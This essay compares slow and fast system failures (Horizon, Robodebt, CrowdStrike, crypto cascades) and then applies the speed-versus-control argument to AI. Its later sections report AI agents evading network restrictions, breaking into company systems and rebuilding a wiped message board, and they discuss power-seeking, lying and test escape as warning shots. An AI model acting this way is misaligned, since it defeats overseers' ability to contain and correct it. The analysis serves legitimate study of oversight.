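Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew this before the first branch used the system, and that postmasters complained almost as soon as it arrived. Between 2000 and 2013 the Post Office nevertheless prosecuted postmasters in England and Wales, using Horizon's figures as proof that money was missing. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland also relied on Horizon data. Courts across the United Kingdom wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held many thousands liable for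 losses. Some went to prison or became bankrupt, and some reportedly killed themselves.

By 2009 the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* was reporting on postmasters who had complained about Horizon and now faced prosecution, bankruptcy or prison. That year a group of them formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, and members of Parliament later took up the cause. A court case with about 555 claimants, including the former postmaster Alan Bates, was not ready until 2016. In 2019 the High Court accepted the claimants' main arguments.

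### Twenty years of denial

Until 2000, anyone using a computer record as evidence in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. Since then, courts have presumed that it was unless someone produces evidence to the contrary. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked the public whether this rule still made sense. According to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze), a defendant often can't produce such evidence when a large institution runs the computer.

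Postmasters could see only their own accounts, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults. In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office knew of serious doubts about Horizon, failed to disclose them and apparently never investigated what the postmasters were saying. The Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof", leaving the accused to prove that no money was missing.

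Horizon could do great harm even if it was rarely wrong. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, and the software wrongly reports a shortfall one time in 10,000. That makes 12 false shortfalls a year. If theft by postmasters causes another 12, half the shortfalls are false, even though the software gets 99.99% of the accounts right. A jury that hears only how reliable the software is may convict innocent postmasters along with guilty ones.

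The Court of Appeal also noted that each successful prosecution seemed to confirm that Horizon was reliable. Every conviction made it harder for the next defendant to cast doubt on the figures. This was a positive feedback loop, but each round took months or years.

In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), the High Court judgment on Horizon's faults, Mr Justice Fraser criticised the Post Office for "institutional obstinacy" and compared its denials to insisting that the earth is flat, the Law Gazette reported. People at Fujitsu had noticed the fault before the system went into use. The delay came at the authorising stage, where the people who could have admitted the fault also had reason to fear the consequences.

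Correcting the convictions was slow too. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal cleared 39 of 42 people, and upheld the other three convictions because they did not depend on Horizon's figures. On 24 May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once, according to the UK government's *Quashed convictions management information* (2024). The notes to the *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* (2024) call this "unprecedented and wholly exceptional". The Act's criteria leave no room for judgement, so Parliament probably cleared a few guilty people too.

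Williams (2026) wrote in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that the other five volumes of his report were still months away. He must first give people he intends to criticise a chance to respond.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, an Australian government scheme known as Robodebt sent debt notices to people who had received welfare payments. It compared the income they had reported with tax office records, using income averaging, which spreads a person's earnings evenly over a period.

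Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income while claiming. Averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The government then asks her to repay money she was entitled to. The method works for people with a steady income, but many people claim benefits because their income has changed.

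The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them.

Robodebt's software raised debts against about 250 people a day on average, a pace that a large office of clerks could have matched. But a clerk who looked at the woman's payslips would have seen when she lost her job. Under the scheme, people who disputed a debt had to find that evidence themselves, sometimes for work they had done years earlier.

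The public was heavily criticising the Robodebt scheme by the end of 2016, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report, yet the scheme ran for almost three more years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* lists several inquiries by oversight agencies and many tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging. But when a tribunal cancelled one person's debt, the method stayed in place for everyone else. Officials also ignored warnings that the scheme might be illegal. The Royal Commission strongly criticised the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office and the Information Commissioner's office, two of the bodies that should have protected the public, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023).

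One recipient, Madeleine Masterton, bypassed the complaints process and went to the Federal Court in 2019 to have her debt wiped. The New Daily (2023) reports that she also wanted to prove on a larger scale that the scheme was unlawful. The court ruled the scheme unlawful that year, and in 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement and cancelled the debts based on averaging. Masterton later told the Royal Commission that she still didn't know how or why her debt had arisen. In its 2023 report, the Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

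### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes software that watches for attacks from inside the core of Windows. It sends out two kinds of update. New versions of the program went out in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Smaller files, which tell the program what new attacks look like, went to all customers at once.

A CrowdStrike update went out at 04:09 Universal Time on 19 July 2024 and caused Windows to crash. The company withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. The outage grounded flights and interrupted hospital care, according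 to the US Government Accountability Office's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024).

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the outage to a counting error. The file made the program check a 21st value when the program had only 20, so it tried to read beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed. Four earlier files of the same type caused no trouble in March and April because they accepted any value in the 21st place, so the program never looked for it. CrowdStrike's tests missed the error for the same reason.

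Those four files are useful evidence because they went to the same customers by the same route, and the program had the same hidden fault. Fast delivery did no harm until a file's contents triggered that fault.

### Tight coupling without a feedback loop

A crashed computer didn't make other computers crash, so there was no positive feedback loop. But the system was tightly coupled. One mistake reached every customer whose computers were online, with no pause for anyone to notice the first crashes. Because the program ran in the core of Windows and loaded early in startup, its failure took down the whole computer. A computer that crashed on startup couldn't download the correction, so withdrawing the file mainly protected computers that had not yet received it.

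Staff therefore had to repair many machines by hand. Microsoft published instructions for starting each one from a USB stick and removing the faulty file. Some computers also needed a key to unlock the disk, and some companies had stored their keys on systems that had crashed too, according to American Banker's *Two key lessons from the CrowdStrike outage*. Defenders had a similar problem in 1988, when the Morris worm clogged the network they needed for sending out repairs. Getting about 99% of the affected software's users back online took until 29 July, ten days after the update.

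A staged release would have limited the damage if the stages had been far enough apart. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of these computers, then to 10%, then to the rest, and had still needed 78 minutes to notice the crashes and withdraw it, a first stage longer than 78 minutes would have kept the file from the other 99%.

| Time between stages | Stages reached before withdrawal | Computers affected |
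|---|---|---|
| No stages | All | 8.5 million |
| 30 minutes | All three | 8.5 million |
| 60 minutes | First two | 850,000 |
| 90 minutes | First only | 85,000 |

CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files. The pause between stages has to be longer than the response time. Customers in the last stage wait longer for protection against a new attack, although CrowdStrike sent the files separately from the program in order to protect customers quickly.

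The remedy fits both explanations of the outage, because stages slow the system down, and the added slack makes it more loosely coupled.

### The forced sales of 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency prices fell sharply after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China. Exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of traders' positions, according to the usual press estimate. That figure is the full size of the positions, which was much larger than the money the traders had put down.

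Most of the trading was in perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. A trader might deposit $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains that a price fall of about 10% wipes out that deposit. The exchange's computers sell the position automatically when the deposit runs low, so that the exchange isn't left with the loss. This forced sale, called a liquidation, can push the price down enough to trigger liquidations of other traders' positions.

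Suppose five groups of traders each hold $50 million of a coin. The exchange will sell the first group's coins if the price falls 5%, the second group's at 7%, and the others' at 9%, 11% and 13%. Each sale lowers the price by another two percentage points. If bad news lowers the price by 4%, the exchange sells nothing. If it lowers the price by 5%, the exchange sells the first group's coins, which takes the fall to 7% and triggers the second sale, and so on until all five groups' coins are sold and the price is down 15%. If there were enough buyers to limit the effect of each sale to one point, the fall would stop at 6%.

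There was probably a second loop. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), which compares seven cascades of this kind, classifies this one as the record "collateral-depeg cascade". Traders often deposit other coins as collateral, including some meant to hold a steady price. If those coins lose value, the deposit shrinks, and the exchange may sell the trader's position even if the price of the coin it is based on hasn't moved.

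The loop resembles portfolio insurance in 1987, except that a crypto exchange's computers do not hold back as the insurers did at first. The exchange also has little reason to give traders extra time. A traditional broker can ask a client for more money and sue for the debt. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) points out that crypto exchanges often can't recover losses later, so a rule has to settle them immediately.

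The exchanges also had a last resort called auto-deleveraging. When an exchange can't sell a losing position at a price that covers the loss, it closes that position against those of winning traders. Hyperliquid closed about $2 billion of positions this way that day, many of them within five minutes, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). Auto-deleveraging helps to break the loop because the exchange doesn't have to sell anything on the open market. But some of the winning traders were probably using their bets to offset the risk of coins they held elsewhere. Once the exchange closed those bets, the traders had a reason to sell the coins, which could spread the fall to other markets.

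It is hard to tell how much each loop contributed. Binance, the largest exchange, no longer publishes records of individual forced sales, so *Where does the criticality live?* infers them from changes in open positions and trading.

### Twelve failures compared

The table lists these four cases alongside eight earlier ones. The coupling ratings are rough judgements based on how much slack people had once the failure began.

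| Failure | Time in which most harm occurred | Coupling | Positive feedback | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | About 2 hours | Tight | No | A newcomer understood the problem |
| Stock market crash, 1987 | 1 day | Tight | Yes | Trading closed, and buyers returned the next day |
| Morris worm, 1988 | Hours | Tight | Yes | Repairs over about 2 days |
| Horizon, from 1999 | About 20 years | Loose | Weak, through convictions | Victims won in court |
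| Code Red, 2001 | 14 hours | Medium | Yes | The worm's own code told it to stop |
| Slammer, 2003 | 10 minutes | Tight | Yes | It ran out of targets, and filters relieved the congestion |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Minutes | Tight | Yes | Probably an automatic 5-second pause |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | Tight | No | Staff stopped the program |
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Over 4 years | Loose | No | Victims won in court |
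| WannaCry, 2017 | Less than a day | Tight | Yes | A researcher registered a web address |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes, then days of repair | Tight | No | The company withdrew the file, and staff repaired machines |
| Crypto forced sales, 2025 | Minutes to hours | Tight | Yes | Probably a shortage of positions left to close |

Seven of the ten fast failures had a strong positive feedback loop, but Three Mile Island, Knight Capital and CrowdStrike were fast and costly without one. Feedback seems to matter most for how much a quicker human response would help. Knight would have lost roughly half as much money if its staff had stopped the program in half the time, but Slammer would still have reached nearly all its targets if network operators had started blocking it in 30 minutes instead of an hour.

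Neither explanation fits the two slow failures well. People could have prevented the harm without acting at machine speed, and Perrow's theory explains little about systems with years of slack. In the ten fast cases, the people in charge wanted the failure to end once they understood it. The Post Office and the Australian government instead defended their systems, and more time doesn't prevent harm if the people with authority refuse to act.

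The evidence has serious limits. It covers only twelve cases, which are well known because they went badly. The table also has no fast failures with loose coupling and no slow ones with tight coupling, so it can't separate the effects of speed and coupling. Such cases must exist, but a fast failure that people catch in time seldom makes the news. Rating the coupling after learning the outcome also risks the circular reasoning that Perrow admitted to.

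Even the sizes of the two incidents are hard to compare. Muffett, in a post also titled *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, notes that the 1988 worm hit up to 10% of connected computers, a far larger share than CrowdStrike's update affected. But airlines and hospitals relied much less on networked computers in 1988.

### Time for the victims to win

Someone who thinks speed is the main danger can reply that Horizon and Robodebt ended as they did because they were slow enough for journalists to investigate and for victims to find each other, raise money and go to court. On this view, a failure that does all its harm in ten minutes leaves no time for that. The Conversation credits activism, journalism, political scrutiny and legal aid with winning a remedy for Robodebt's victims.

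This is a good argument because slow failures can be corrected from outside, even when the people in charge resist. But the correction came too late for many people. Three of the 39 people the Court of Appeal cleared in 2021 had already died.

Slow failures were also easier for institutions to deny. Horizon's false shortfalls appeared in one branch at a time, so each postmaster could look like an isolated thief. CrowdStrike could hardly deny a failure that crashed millions of computers on the same morning, and it published a detailed explanation within three weeks. Most of the computers were working again within ten days, but some of Horizon's victims waited more than 20 years for redress.

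The reply is therefore strongest for failures that are both fast and irreversible. The fast failures in the table caused some permanent losses, but most of the computers and markets recovered. The fictional drones in the strait are closer to the kind of failure the argument concerns, because they could sink a ship before either side's officers understood what was happening.

The public also mostly hears about the slow failures in which the victims won. If Alan Bates and the other claimants had given up in 2015, hundreds of people would probably still have criminal records, and most of the public would have no reason to doubt Horizon's figures.

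## 2021 to 2026: the argument applied to AI as a whole

In each of the failures described so far, people could eventually identify what had to be stopped, such as a trading program, a worm or an accounting system. Since about 2021, writers on AI have applied the speed argument to many systems, firms and governments changing at once. No one can shut all of that down, so the question is whether people can still notice where things are heading and change course in time.

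### Warnings and the time to use them

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, written in 2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers AI systems that seek power their makers never meant them to have. He expects weak systems to do this clumsily, for example by lying to people or trying to break out of a test environment. He calls such incidents warning shots, because they reveal a problem while the system is still easy to correct.

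If powerful systems follow soon after the first warnings, researchers and governments have less time to act on those warnings. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that people can make some decisions quickly, such as recalling a product. The lack of time would therefore matter most where a response requires new research or an agreement between many parties.

But he doubts that slow progress would be enough. People can recognise a problem without being able to solve it. Developers who penalise a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people would detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people would catch, so the warnings could stop while the problem remains. And some developers will carry on anyway, for profit or to keep up with rivals. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus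 in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse.

An incident in 2026 fits both parts of his account. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got round network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. When OpenAI wiped a message board the agents had been using, they built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

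In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the industry must improve its most capable systems more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. But the leaders of the main AI companies also said that none of them could slow down alone, and the race continued even though people took the warning seriously.

### The general argument

In 2024 AI Impacts set out the general argument in four steps:

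1. Advances in AI may bring very rapid change in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change reduces people's control, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. Events could become so fast that people play almost no part in them.
4. If people are not continually involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

"Speed" can mean four things here, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

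| What gets faster | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI systems act faster than the people they replace | Strong, as in trading |
| Developers produce new AI systems faster than people produced earlier technologies of similar importance | Growing, as AI does more AI research |
| AI produces other new technologies, such as weapons, faster | Strong in mathematics, weaker where people must build and test things |
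| Technology changes society faster | Weak |

A program that trades in milliseconds may leave society much the same for years, while machines that take hours over each task could change it quickly if enough firms adopt them at once.

AI Impacts lists five counterarguments:

- AI may not accelerate progress much more than other kinds of technology do.
- Deliberate steering may have had little to do with civilisation's survival.
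- AI will probably speed up the response to risks too.
- Anyone who predicts something as rare as the destruction of humanity needs strong evidence.
- The same argument would justify worry about many technologies, so it may be poor at picking out the dangerous ones.

### How quickly change reaches people

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-developed case against rapid change. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to use the products. Invention can be very fast, but using a product well means changing habits, jobs and sometimes laws, so they expect AI's largest effects to take decades.

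Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and learned to organise and train workers differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults said they used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Where mistakes can cause serious harm, developers can't speed up learning by letting a system fail repeatedly. The program AlphaZero learned to play board games better than any person by playing against itself for a few hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop.

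The survey is now old, and AI agents can do much more than the chatbots of 2024. But in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that a technical breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if it improves rapidly. This makes the view hard to test by looking at what AI can do, and a better test is whether large organisations change how they work within a few years.

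*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the reply. Highly capable systems might remove the obstacles to their own adoption by learning on the job and adapting to each organisation, and competition would push firms to adopt them quickly. A slow start is also weak evidence that the effects will stay slow, since electricity started slowly too. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also accepts that the effects may be gradual at first.

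A more serious gap in the case is that it mostly concerns people who adopt AI carefully. Criminals don't wait for regulators or worry about liability as a hospital does, and a bank that has never used AI can still lose money to an attacker who has. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said on 30 November 2026 that there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the country's work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

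The evidence that AI brings rapid change is strong for attacks and some kinds of research, but so far weak for society as a whole.

### Late sensing, late decisions and late action

Faster change reduces control only if people can't respond faster too. Chin and colleagues show how each part of a control loop can run late:

- **Sensing:** A political party relies on a poll that is months old and stops campaigning in an area where a scandal has since cost it the lead.
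- **Deciding:** A paramedic arrives to find several critical patients, and the number of choices and the urgency delay any choice at all.
- **Acting:** A doctor prescribes the right antibiotic, but the patient gets it after the infection has spread.

Institutions can fall behind in the same way. In the early 2000s, civilian ambulance crews could give worse treatment for severe limb bleeding by following the standard rules, because the rules lagged behind new evidence in favour of tourniquets.

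All of these delays can occur even when the machine is slow, and extra time does not guarantee a good decision. In 2018 an Uber test car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, about twice as long as an average driver needs to take back the wheel. The car's software failed to classify her correctly as a pedestrian or to predict her path.

AI can also overwhelm people through volume. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with fake evidence and journals with fake papers. Suppose a court can decide 100 cases a week and AI raises the number of new cases from 100 to 120 a week. After a year the backlog is 1,040 cases, and a new case waits more than ten weeks, even though the judges work as fast as before and no single case is urgent.

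The hopeful reply is that AI will help people respond. Carlsmith expects the world that faces power-seeking AI to have much better defences, some of them built with AI. The table uses invented figures for a regulator dealing with a new kind of fraud. In this example, AI makes the fraud spread ten times faster and speeds up every part of the regulator's response except getting approval.

| | Noticing | Understanding | Authorising | Acting | Response time | Time available |
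|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 days | 25 days | 10 days | 5 days | 100 days | 150 days |
| With AI | 6 days | 2.5 days | 10 days | 0.5 days | 19 days | 15 days |

The regulator now responds more than five times as fast but still misses the deadline. Approval used to take a tenth of the response time and now takes more than half. If approval took five days, the regulator would meet the deadline with a day to spare.

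### A proof that a computer could check

People can keep control of work that moves faster than they do if something reliable checks the result. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). They proved that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the external force on the fluid is smooth.

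The agents worked for up to 880,000 hours in total, which would take a mathematician working 2,000 hours a year up to 440 years. Nobody could have supervised the work as it happened, but this wasn't necessary because a computer checked the finished proof.

Several things make this possible. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, and a proof contains everything needed to judge it. Checking each step is far easier than finding it. People still have to check that the formal statement of the theorem means what they intended, but the statement is much shorter than the proof. A wrong proof does no harm before it is checked.

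Most decisions lack these advantages. In an example Narayanan and Kapoor give from law, an AI system that sorts legal requests by subject is easy to test because each request has a correct category. A court filing is harder to test because it has no single correct version, and good lawyers disagree about strategy. It may take years to learn whether a new tax or a hiring decision was right, and the answer may also depend on what people wanted from it. By then the decision has affected people, and nobody can rerun those years with a different choice.

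A check can also measure the wrong thing. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs in testing was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which comes too late to help predict it.

Even the Navier–Stokes result led to a dispute that no proof checker can settle. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. People will have to work out who knew what and when, at the usual slow pace.

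### When AI builds AI

AI research falls between these cases. A computer can time a new training method or score a model on a test, but it can't prove that the model will behave well in situations the test didn't cover. If AI does more of the research, developers may get new systems much faster than they can learn what the previous ones will do.

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued the use of its research agents in September 2026 at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. That figure measures how much the agents ran, not what they discovered, but it suggests that people already direct much more research than they do by hand.

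On 30 November Burnham told a House of Commons committee that AI could soon begin to improve itself "without human direction" (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). He asked countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20, a group of large economies, to reach a deal in 2027.

The day before, the heads of the government's AI Security Institute had written to him that there were "no known methods" for making sure an AI model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current techniques could keep more capable systems safe. Their warning is about missing knowledge as well as speed, because slower development would give researchers more time to find such methods, but they might still fail.

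Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would change much, because an AI system can't redesign the outside world that limits it. It would still need people to test its products, change their habits and sometimes change the law. In 2025 they also thought researchers were nowhere near self-improvement, a view that is harder to defend now that agents do so much of the research. Their point about the outside world is stronger, but it is less reassuring if a system can do harm from inside the laboratory, as OpenAI's agents did.

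### Two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that organisations give control to AI rather than having it taken from them. They do so "one delegation at a time", until nobody is in a position to say no. In their account, control has three conditions. Someone inside the organisation must have the authority to stop a system and must answer for letting it run. Someone independent must check that decision from outside. Both must also have time to act while they can still change the outcome, because authority and independence are worth little without it.

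To measure the time, they want each AI company to publish how long it spent building a new system and how long an independent team spent checking it. The company would also say in advance which checks it must finish before its next important step. They call unfinished checks that carry over from one system to the next "review debt".

Suppose a company finishes a new system every four months, and one team needs six months to check each. After two years the company has built six systems and the team has checked three. A second team would stop the backlog from growing, but each check would still end two months after the company had finished the next system. Only a faster check or a pause in building would let the company learn from one system before it finishes the next.

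Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the two clocks have limits. The length of a check doesn't show how good it was, and a company that keeps its own clocks can start one late. Publishing the numbers doesn't slow anyone down, so they want an outsider to have the power to stop a company, first under a contract and later by law.

They also regard the lack of time for checking as a choice made under competitive pressure. If they are right, people could end up with almost no role in events because they agreed to it step by step, rather than because the machines were too fast to stop. Competition makes the choice hard to reverse, much as a country would find it hard to keep an officer in the loop if its rival didn't.

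### Was anyone steering?

The last step of AI Impacts' argument assumes that people's continuing choices have kept the future tolerable so far. Some writers think nobody was ever in control. The theorists Watson and Brezovec, for example, hold that an outsider can disturb a political system or a public debate but never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that a shepherd with a dog can get a flock where he wants it without directing every sheep. Similarly, exchanges can limit a crash by halting trading, without deciding what anyone buys. But this shows only that people can steer a market, which is much easier than steering a civilisation.

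Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This works without anyone directing it. If AI takes over most of these roles, the institutions will have less reason to serve people, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

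Their evidence is mostly historical. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, and tend to be less answerable to them. Oil states still need some people to run them, so the comparison may understate the danger. It may also overstate the danger, since citizens could vote for protections while they still have influence.

"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control without a sudden jump in what AI can do. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that don't, so each has a reason to hand more decisions to AI. The companies that gain can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them gain more. This feedback loop would work even if it ran slowly, so the paper is closer to the rival view, that structure causes the loss of control, than to the speed argument.

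Speed still makes the problem they describe worse. They worry that AI will create harmful ideas and manipulative content faster than people learn to resist them. If a new kind of scam appears every five years and people take three years to learn to recognise it, they never face more than one unfamiliar scam at a time. If one appears every six months, they face about six at a time, even though they learn just as quickly.

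People may also notice the problem late because the early signs are good. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated all the work. A government that judged the effects of AI by wages would be reassured for years, much as Wiener's factory owner was while his unsold bottles piled up. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy and the share of major company decisions that AI makes.

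*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios, noting that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Kulveit and colleagues assume less progress than people who expect a sudden takeover, but their argument still requires AI to become better than people at most jobs. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Slowing it down would give people more time to find one, but this would help little if those with the power to act benefit from carrying on, as with Horizon and Robodebt.

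### How much the argument has to prove

AI Impacts presents this as an argument about human extinction, which is much harder to support than a claim about lost control. If each of its four steps had a 70% chance of being true, given the earlier ones, the whole argument would have a 24% chance. That would be alarming enough to act on, but the 70% figures would be guesses. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step of a catastrophe doesn't support the others. A market crash or a regional war, however fast, would leave most people alive and able to rebuild.

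Under the condition for control, the test is whether harm becomes irreversible before people can respond. The objection that the argument applies to too many technologies would be fair if the only test were whether they spread quickly. A flash war could cause irreversible harm within minutes. A rushed change in how offices work probably wouldn't, because firms can change back as long as they still employ people who know how to do the work.
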